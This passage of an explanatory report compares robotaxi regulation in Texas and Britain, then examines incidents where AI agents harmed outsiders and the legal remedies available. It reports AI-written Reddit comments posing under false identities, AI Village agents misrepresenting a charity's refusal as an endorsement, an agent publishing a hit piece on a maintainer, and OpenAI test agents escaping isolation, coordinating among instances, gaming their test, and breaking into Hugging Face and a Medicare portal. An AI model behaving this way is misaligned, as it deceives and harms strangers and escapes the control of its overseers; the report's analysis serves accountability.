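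The law might not have covered Tesla's original pilot even if it had been in force. It defines a human driver as someone in the car who controls all or part of the driving task, which includes braking and monitoring the road. A company could argue that a monitor with a stop button fits that definition, so the company needs no authorization.

#### When Texas can stop a service

TxDMV can act against a car whose operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. It must first send the company a notice with its evidence and allow a reasonable period to correct the problem. If the company certifies that it has done so and explains how, it keeps its authorization. Otherwise, TxDMV issues a decision. The company then has 10 days to ask for a review, which may take another 10, and a suspension takes effect only after that. The company can then request a hearing. If the state does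 not hold one within 60 days, the authorization is automatically reinstated.

The department can suspend an authorization immediately only when the company fails to keep its paperwork up to date. California suspended Cruise immediately, but under the Texas procedure the company could have kept operating while it worked on a fix. Local police can still stop a robotaxi that breaks traffic law and ticket the company, but this does not stop the rest of the fleet from operating.

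The public can report concerns online through a process announced in TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). The department says it is unlikely to act on complaints below the serious-injury threshold. Residents of a neighborhood with many near-misses would have to argue that one of them was likely to end in serious injury.

#### Why Austin cannot add rules

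The new law lets state agencies regulate automated cars as long as the rules do not discriminate against them, but it still bars cities and counties from regulating how the cars operate. Companies therefore avoid a different set of rules in each city, but Austin cannot keep robotaxis away from a school at drop-off time, cap the fleet or require a monitor. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* can do little more than list the operators and how residents can contact them. It lists Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as deployed, Avride and a Volkswagen company as testing, and Motional as mapping the streets.

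The state's register listed Tesla Robotaxi, LLC as authorized on the first day of enforcement, according to EVMagz. According to Parameter's figures from that week, Waymo had 577 vehicles, Avride 317, Nuro 47, Tesla 42 and Zoox 35. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists sixteen companies, several of them truck developers, as having filed an emergency plan, but filing a plan is only one part of the application.

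### Britain's standard and its early permits

Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard that Texas does not set. British courts already apply a similar test to people, whose driving is careless if it falls below what the court would expect of a competent and careful driver. The Act's standard is higher than that of the average driver, to whom Waymo compares its cars, but it is harder to measure because nobody keeps separate crash records for careful drivers.

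Most of the Act will not apply until the second half of 2027. Each authorized car will then have one company legally responsible for how it drives. A licensed operator, which may be the same company, will have to deal with problems during trips with nobody in the driver's seat.

The Act also provides for independent inspectors who will investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does in the United States. Until they start work, an injured pedestrian depends on the police and the licensing agencies to find out what happened. Operators running pilots must give the licensing agencies all relevant data after a reported incident.

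The government brought the Act's passenger permits forward so that small driverless pilots could start earlier, and the scheme opened on May 15, 2026. Permits can last up to five years, but the first will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) explains that a driverless passenger service needs three approvals:

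1. A special order exempts the car from rules that it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended.
2. The government lists the car as able to drive itself safely in at least some conditions.
3. The operator receives a permit to carry passengers.

The Vehicle Certification Agency assesses whether the car can drive safely. It audits how the company develops and tests its system, reviews the safety case, and runs spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation to check the company's evidence. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) assesses the operator, grants the permit and enforces it.

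Two of the requirements would exclude practices that Texas allows. Remote staff may advise the car but not steer it. The guidance also says that a vehicle without a driver's seat or manual controls is unlikely to be approved under current rules, which would keep the Cybercab out for now.

Other conditions help people outside the car. Operators must report collisions and near misses within 24 hours. Vehicles must display contact details for complaints, and operators must keep incident records for at least three years. Victims should be able to see those records where data protection law allows.

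### What London can refuse

A taxi-like service also needs the consent of every local licensing authority in its area, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). The government's guidance for local bodies, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), gives the authority six weeks to respond. If it misses the deadline, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having agreed. The authority may consider congestion, parking or the size of the fleet, but it does not have to assess whether the car drives safely. It cannot attach conditions to its consent, so it has to negotiate any changes before the formal request arrives.

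This gives London much more influence than Austin, but mainly at the start. TfL must consent again if the operator wants to add vehicles. If TfL wants the service stopped after a crash, it can only make its case to DVSA. In its October report, *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee called for the permit power to move to TfL. The committee also wants TfL to be able to set fleet limits, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

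### Trials with a driver

A trial with a safety driver needs neither TfL's consent nor a safety case. According to a separate code of practice, a company may test any level of automation on any British road if it complies with existing law, which requires a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver or operator who is ready, able and willing to take control. That person may be outside the car, and is as responsible for it as any other driver. The code also makes recommendations, but the legal minimum it describes is close to what Arizona required when Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg. A trial in London could therefore depend as heavily on one person's attention as Uber's did.

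The only robotaxis known to be carrying paying passengers in London by late 2026 have a human driver. Uber and the British company Wayve started the service on September 3. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category for ordinary minicabs. A licensed driver must therefore sit at the wheel and stay legally responsible throughout the trip. A Bloomberg reporter who took a ride saw the driver's hands hovering over the steering wheel.

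TfL approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly, and 12 were available at launch (Kersley, 2026, *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*). Waymo has driven on London's public roads since around January, and Lyft also announced plans for a service there (Stonham, 2026, *Uber and Lyft join Waymo in starting Robotaxi services in London*).

In early September, Popa reported that no operator had completed even the first stage of London's driverless permit process. On November 1, EconoTimes reported that the Uber and Wayve cars still carried drivers. The government had originally promised robotaxis in London by the spring. Anonymous sources blamed TfL for not publishing its guidelines, but Kersley also points to disputes inside TfL, politics at City Hall and the limits of the technology.

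A June 2026 YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners for the London Assembly found that 42 percent opposed the introduction of robotaxis.

### Texas and Britain compared

| | Texas | Britain (driverless pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required beforehand | Written statements from the company | Safety case, audits and spot tests |
| Local consent | None; cities may not regulate | Licensing authority must agree; six weeks' silence counts as consent |
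| Reporting | Crashes to NHTSA; changes in paperwork to the state within 30 days | Collisions and dangerous near-misses within 24 hours |
| Power to stop | TxDMV, after notice and time to correct the problem | DVSA can suspend or withdraw the permit; the government can revoke the special order |
| Who compensates an injured pedestrian | The company or its insurer, if she proves fault or a defect | The car's insurer, without proof of fault |

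The last row matters most to someone who has already been hurt. Texas applies its ride-hailing insurance rules to robotaxis. The rules require $1 million of cover during a ride, but only $50,000 per injured person while a car waits for its next booking. A large company could pay more from its own funds, but a small one might not be able to. An injured pedestrian would also have to show that the company was careless or the car defective.

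Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an injured bystander would only have to show that the car caused the accident while driving itself. The insurer would pay her, less a reduction if she was careless too, and could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. But this rule covers only listed cars that nobody needs to monitor. If a Wayve car with a driver injures a Londoner today, she has to bring an ordinary claim against that driver and prove negligence.

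Supporters of the Texas approach can point to more than 1,000 authorized robotaxis in the state, most of them Waymo's. Waymo's cars have had far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have, so spending a year reviewing such a company's paperwork could result in injuries that its cars would have prevented. A small pilot also could not prove a car safe in advance. This is a good argument for admitting Waymo quickly, but a weaker one for admitting a newcomer, since Texas requires the same statements from a company with no record as from one with tens of millions of driverless miles.

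In *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament, on behalf of the British government, that safety will be independently assessed, monitored and enforced. Assessors can question a company's safety case and refuse permission until the answers are satisfactory, which pedestrians cannot do for themselves. Khastgir (2026), in *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*, adds that companies gain a clear legal route to a commercial service. But the scheme has yet to put a driverless taxi on London's streets, so it is too early to judge how well the assessors question companies.

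Crash data cannot yet show which regulatory system protects bystanders better. Texas has driverless miles under a law it began enforcing only in May 2026, and London has no driverless miles. Waymo's results are not evidence that Tesla's cars are safe. The London Assembly's committee also doubts that American results will carry over to London's crowded, irregular streets, and British pedestrians may legally cross most roads wherever they like.

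London's current trial is too small to settle the question. If all 15 cars drove 100 miles a day for a year, they would cover about 550,000 miles. Even with no injury crashes, the true rate could still be as high as about 5.5 per million miles, by the calculation used for California's test miles. That is roughly twice the human rate in Waymo's American comparison. The drivers would also be partly responsible for a clean record. To learn how the software would do alone, TfL needs to know how often they took over and what would probably have happened otherwise. It could ask Uber and Wayve for those records before it consents to removing the drivers.

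## AI agents that contacted strangers on the internet

Someone whom an AI agent contacts online may not know that it is an AI, and may never find out who runs it. In three cases between late 2024 and early 2026, people dealt with AI systems without having agreed to. The harms were deception, lost time and damage to reputation, which accident law handles poorly. Nobody was physically hurt, and the agents did not break into anyone's computers, though OpenAI's test agents later did.

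### Undisclosed AI comments on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to replies they find convincing. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich answered posts there with AI-written comments without telling anyone.

The researchers' draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how software assigned each post at random to one of three treatments. In one, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For every post, AI models then wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes.

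The number of comments varies by source. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) gives 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in the archive that the forum's moderators later released. The researchers' draft mentions 1,061 posts, but its results cover only 478 because the researchers left out posts that had since disappeared from the forum.

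| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with the poster's profile | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, trained on past successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human replies | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI replies were three to six times as likely as human ones to earn a delta, but this comparison overstates their advantage. The human figure averages all direct replies, including hasty ones, while each AI reply was selected from 16 drafts. Leaving out more than half the posts could also have skewed the result. A delta records only a concession made during a debate, and the poster may return to the old view a week later. Even so, the personalized replies did better than about 98 percent of the forum's most successful human debaters, so the models were probably very good at this task.

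The profiling was the experiment's most intrusive step, but it seems to have gained the researchers almost nothing measurable. The difference between 18 and 17 percent is well within the margin of error.

The accounts claimed false identities in addition to not being labeled as AI. One described being a male survivor of statutory rape. Others posed as a trauma counselor and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to classify the archived comments, with human checks on samples, and found that 42.9 percent claimed a personal, professional or social identity in the first person. The researchers who ran the accounts said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, so a person had read and approved the comment by the invented rape survivor.

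Technology researchers said in a statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that the experiment also harmed the marginalized groups that the accounts impersonated, the forum itself and public trust in science. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't.

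### An ethics review without force

The draft says the university's ethics committee approved the study, but a university spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the committee's advice was not legally binding. According to the university, the committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full.

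The researchers broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, as they later admitted, and told nobody until the experiment was over. They falsely told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data." According to the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the moderators' announcement to the forum, the researchers also switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without going back to the committee.

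The moderators could have refused the experiment on the forum's behalf, as a public authority can refuse a road test, and they say they would have. But the researchers first wrote to them on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended. Reddit had removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms, but 13 were still active when the moderators told the forum about the experiment on April 26. According to the draft, no user had ever said they suspected that an AI wrote the comments.

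The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to apologize, advise against publication, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The university first replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that the risks were "minimal" and did not justify suppressing the results. Samia Hurst, a Geneva bioethicist, disagrees with this reasoning. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she said that people who take part in a study provide a service and must know the risks, even when they are low.

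After the story became public, Reddit's chief lawyer announced "formal legal demands." Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that the researchers apologized and decided not to publish. The university promised a stricter review process that would include consulting online communities before experiments.

Users who felt wronged could complain to the university, but they still could not find out who had run the study. The university said in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. The researchers had asked the moderators for anonymity, and neither the moderators nor the university would name them.

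### The AI Village's emails

The AI Village is a public demonstration, run by the nonprofit Sage, in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals while anyone can watch online. Each agent has a computer and an email account. The project began in April 2025 with four agents and had grown to 27, running eight hours a day, by the time Asterisk published *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

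The first wave of emails came in the fall of 2025, when the agents' goals were to reduce global poverty and create a popular puzzle game. Over two weeks, the agents running on Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the organizers' account, says most of the emails contained factual errors. Most also went to addresses the agents had made up, so only a few dozen reached anyone.

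The errors grew as the agents repeated them. Heifer International, a charity, twice declined to use a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. One agent described the rejection to the others as "social proof," and agents later emailed other charities claiming that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Emails about the game included made-up testimonials from teachers. The false claims about Heifer could have harmed the charity as well as the recipients, since anyone who believed them would have thought Heifer endorsed a tool it had turned down.

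On December 25 the goal was to do random acts of kindness. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank famous programmers, including Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed what happened from the project's public logs. The agent found Pike's email address by opening a version of one of his public code changes that displays it. About six minutes after reporting that it had found the address, the agent had sent him six paragraphs of praise. Pike posted an obscene reply on the social network Bluesky and wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

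The agents took the goal to mean sending "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers," according to the organizers' summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation*. After two recipients, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained, the agents began designing an opt-in service.

The email named the project and carried a notice that it came from an AI system, so Pike could tell who was responsible. But the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5," and some people blamed Anthropic, which was not involved in the experiment.

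Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI, expected the errors and objected mainly to letting software take up strangers' time with no human review. He thought a person should decide whether to contact a stranger. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied that agents need to interact with the real world for people to learn how well they do real tasks, such as running a shop or organizing an event. He expected the wasted time to be "pretty minimal," but conceded that the team should probably have acted when the agents began emailing organizations about poverty. Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness* called Binksmith's reply "breezy."

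The team then instructed the agents not to send unsolicited email. Willison at first thought that closing the agents' email accounts would be safer, but then realized that an agent with a web browser could open a free account elsewhere. Stronger protection would require restricting which websites the agents can use, but that would also rule out some of the tasks the project exists to show.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

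Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, submitted a small change meant to make the code run faster. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, as Willison (2026) described the next day.

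Shambaugh called the post an attempt to damage his reputation. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he said that a person who found it by searching for his name would probably be confused, but would hopefully ask him about it or look up the original exchange. He was less sure what another AI agent would do. An agent screening job applicants for an employer, for instance, might repeat the accusation without checking it, and he would never find out.

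In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that the news site Ars Technica, in its coverage of the incident, had quoted him saying things he never said. He guessed that the reporters had asked a chatbot for quotes and that it made some up because his site blocks AI agents. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes.

The agent's owner later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account, copied on Longterm Wiki, the owner called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, inside an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This kept the owner's personal data from leaking but didn't protect anyone else, because the agent could still publish on the open internet.

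It is unclear how far a person directed the attack. The owner might have asked for the post, or given the agent a combative personality and left the rest to it, or learned of the post only afterwards. The owner's anonymous statement can't settle this, because the owner has an interest in the answer and outsiders can't question someone they can't identify. The owner is more clearly responsible for what came next. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared, and the owner did not explain why.

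The owner was also best placed to prevent the post, by requiring approval before the agent published anything about a named person. The companies whose models the agent used could have noticed less, because the owner switched between several providers and no single company saw everything the agent did. Shambaugh could close the request but not take down the post. He could see the agent's account name, but he learned something about the owner only because the owner chose to write.

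### Remedies without a physical injury

Pike would probably get nothing from a negligence claim in an American court. A claimant has to prove damage as well as carelessness, and courts mostly take damage to mean injury to a person or property. They are reluctant to compensate lost time, annoyance or even financial loss without such injury. One reason is that a single careless act can cause tiny losses to a vast number of people, and hearing all their claims would cost far more than the losses.

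Other kinds of claim face the same difficulty. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), Intel sued a former employee for trespass to its computers after he sent critical emails to thousands of its staff. The California Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails had not damaged the computers or slowed them down, and the time employees spent on the emails was not an injury to the machines. The federal spam law doesn't help Pike either, because it mainly covers commercial email and gives ordinary recipients no right to sue.

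Defamation law protects reputation, so Shambaugh would not need to show a physical injury. He would have to show that the post made a false statement of fact about him, that other people read it, and that whoever was responsible had at least been careless. Calling someone prejudiced usually counts as opinion, so a false account of what he had done would be easier to sue over.

He would also have to sue the owner, since an AI agent is not a legal person. An owner who never read the post might deny fault. A court could ask whether a careful person would let an agent publish unread attacks on named people, and why this one was still running days later. To find the owner, Shambaugh could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the agent's hosting companies to hand over their records. American courts usually want some evidence for a claim before they unmask an anonymous writer, and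 a volunteer might reasonably decide that the legal fees aren't worth it.

Privacy law may be more useful to the Reddit users. Swiss law gives special protection to information about people's ethnicity and political views, which the researchers' software tried to infer. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, told Swissinfo that she was concerned about reports of profiling. She had not opened a formal investigation, and would first have to establish whether the university or individual researchers had run the study. The researchers could argue that a profile of a pseudonymous account does not identify anyone, although 100 posts and comments may contain enough detail to identify the account's owner.

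A privacy claim would address the profiling but not the false identities. In the United States, a fraud claim usually requires a financial loss, and a claim for emotional distress usually requires outrageous conduct and severe suffering. Someone who had confided in the account posing as a rape survivor would have the best chance of winning. Reddit has a stronger case than its users because the researchers broke its user agreement, but any money it won would go to the company, not the users.

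### Small harms as the price of learning

People who run such experiments often argue that the experiments teach the public something important and burden each stranger very little. The Zurich researchers said their subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. *My pitch for the AI Village*, by a donor who decided to give the project $100,000, suggests a budget of about $4 million a year. The argument has some force, because if AI agents present a charity's refusal as an endorsement, businesses should know before they let agents answer their mail.

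Tests with real people in ordinary settings can also correct laboratory results. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments, which put people into openly persuasive conversations, probably overstate the danger to democracy. The result doesn't show that the Reddit comments were harmless, because people on r/changemyview ask for counterarguments and in that respect are more like the participants in the openly persuasive conversation.

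One small project takes little of strangers' time. If 50 people each spent two minutes on an AI Village email, they lost less than two hours between them. But if 100,000 recipients each lose one minute, the total is about 1,667 hours, or nearly 42 forty-hour weeks. The AI Village's 27 agents could send that many emails in about 46 days if each sent one every six minutes for eight hours a day.

Adding up minutes like this has a weakness, because nobody in the example loses 42 weeks. Hansson's point that it matters who bears a risk helps the defense, since taking a minute from each of many people is easier to justify than taking a year from one. But agents don't spread their messages evenly, because they write to people whose work and addresses are public, such as programmers, journalists and charity staff. If 1,000 projects each send the same maintainer one message that takes a minute to read,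 that person loses almost 17 hours. Matplotlib's volunteers already handle a large volume of AI-generated code. Each sender can truthfully say that their message took only a minute, and since sending costs almost nothing, they have little reason to stop.

The other harms were serious even at a small scale. One blog post was enough to threaten Shambaugh's reputation, and a few dozen accounts were enough to make people on r/changemyview doubt whom they were talking to. Adding up the minutes people lost does not measure either harm.

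The experimenters could also have learned much of this without involving strangers. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview. People can also consent to a study without being told whether they are talking to an AI. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), all participants gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

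The AI Village's most useful finding about email was that the agents made false claims, and this finding hardly depended on the emails being delivered. The organizers found the claims by reading what the agents had written, and most of those emails went to addresses that did not exist. The agents did need a charity to turn them down before they could misreport its answer, but a volunteer could have played that role.

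## OpenAI test agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which it had AI agents look for and exploit weaknesses in software. It did not mean to involve outsiders, and it put the agents in a test environment cut off from outside networks. The isolation failed, and between July 11 and July 13 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers and had no part in the test.

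### The break-in as Hugging Face saw it

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, with AI software that sorts security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the intruder reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model it used or who was running it. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

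The attack log held more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face first tried to analyze it with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. It then analyzed the log with a freely downloadable model on its own computers. OpenAI had switched off comparable safeguards for the test agents to measure everything the models could do, so for a few days Hugging Face faced restrictions that the agents attacking it did not.

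OpenAI later described the damage more fully in a technical report. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents also reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the test. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models that other developers download from it. Such tampering could have spread the harm much further.

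In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the same incident, using exposed credentials.

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by searching Hugging Face for solutions to the test instead of working them out. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the research organization Redwood Research examined the agents' behavior, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another. METR found that about 700 joined the attack and that they seemed more interested in how the test was scored than in stealing the answers. Either way, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

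### How Hugging Face learned who had attacked it

On July 17, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. On July 20, OpenAI told Hugging Face that the attacker was probably OpenAI's own software, and it told the public the next day.

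The two sides of the later lawsuit describe this discovery differently. OpenAI first said that its security team found the activity, while California says the company learned that it had lost control only from Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline partly supports both accounts. Its alert was internal but concerned other activity, and OpenAI could identify the victim only because Hugging Face had investigated and published first. A smaller company without a security team might not have noticed anything.

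After learning of the breach, OpenAI quickly stopped the evaluation and cut the research environment's outside connections. By July 25, it had halted all work on the prototype model mainly responsible. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings. It also gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions for defensive work, which addressed the problem with the safety filters. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

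### The Medicare portal

Australia waited much longer to be told. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into restricted files connected with a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the government on September 10. The company said the agent had seen aggregate data and file names but no patient records.

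Prime Minister Anthony Albanese considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable." He described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI to*). By November his government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

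Some of the delay in telling the public arose within the Australian government. It had known about the breach for almost two weeks when the story broke on September 23, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays among officials.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | July 11–13 | June |
| OpenAI's notice to the victim | July 20 | September 10 |
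| Time from break-in to notice | 7 to 9 days | About 10 to 14 weeks |
| First public report | July 16, by Hugging Face | September 23 |

These figures include time when OpenAI did not know about the break-ins. It notified Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. It may have discovered the Medicare breach only during the review of past agent activity that it began after the July attack. If so, part of the delay was a failure to detect the breach, and the rest was a failure to report it. Victims need both detection and notification to be quick, because until they are told, they can't replace stolen credentials, look for further damage or warn their own customers.

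American law does little to speed up notice to the victim of a break-in. State breach-notification laws generally require an organization to tell people when it loses their personal data, but they do not require whoever caused the break-in to tell the organization. OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face therefore depended mostly on its own policy.

OpenAI has since published a list of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Fortune reported that the list had reached 19 by October 16, though most of the cases were months old, from May or June. Publishing the list suggests some openness, and it lets outsiders see patterns that no single victim could. But California says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, so the difference does not prove that OpenAI is concealing victims. Still, given the difference,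 an outside organization can't take its absence from the list as proof that no agent entered its systems.

### California's lawsuit

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) had already written to OpenAI on August 4 on behalf of a group of US states, accusing the company of not checking that its isolated environment was actually isolated. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24.

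California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16. The legal grounds appear in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state relies on two laws:

- The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. California alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled people by promising that its tests took place under strict control.
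- Public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Older cases concern things like polluted air and blocked roads. California argues that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet.

California says that companies developing powerful models must do so safely and openly, and that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from their experiments. Bonta told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

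No court has yet ruled on any of this. OpenAI has acknowledged some of the facts the state relies on, but not the state's conclusions.

| California's allegation | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removed protections from the models it tested | Acknowledged; the aim was to measure their full abilities |
| It ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Staff saw some signs; the leaders in charge of incidents did not grasp their significance |
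| It lost control of agents more than 80 times | According to the state, OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office |
| It obstructed the state's investigation | OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |
| The attack was foreseeable | OpenAI calls it the result of a rare and unexpected combination of events |

OpenAI said in a press statement that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation and its new safeguards.

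Other companies seem to have the problem too. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic and three other developers on November 12. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police. If every lab knew that its agents might escape, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected this attack.

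#### What a win would do for the victims

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them. The state is also seeking repayment of money that people and organizations lost, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would come to $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for each customer who received a misleading statement. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

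Hugging Face might get nothing under the Unfair Competition Law, because repayment normally covers money that the defendant received from the victim, and OpenAI received none of what Hugging Face spent on repairs. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim. For a trespass claim, its damage is clearer than Intel's was in *Hamidi*, because the agents ran code on its machines and it had to rebuild some of them. But trespass requires an intentional act, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the test environment. A negligence claim fits better, and OpenAI's main defense would be that it could not have foreseen the attack.

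### The warnings before July

The law treats harm as foreseeable if a reasonable company would have expected harm of that general kind, even if it could not have predicted exactly how the accident would happen. OpenAI says the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, but a company that builds software to discover unknown flaws should expect it to find some.

OpenAI's own report contains the best evidence on what the company knew.

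| Date (2026) | Event | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some instances |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert led staff to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system | Took the system offline and added restrictions |
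| July 7 | | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again | Did not detect it |

OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response, but says this is clear only in hindsight. That is a fair point about the small incidents in May, which staff had to pick out from an enormous amount of agent activity. It is much less convincing for July 5, because by then OpenAI knew that agents in this test had taken over a system they had no permission to control, and it resumed testing two days later.

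The later review also found that in May some agents had used exposed tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July attack. If staff knew about the token use at the time, they could have foreseen the particular victim as well as the type of harm. If they did not know, a court would have to ask whether they should have looked.

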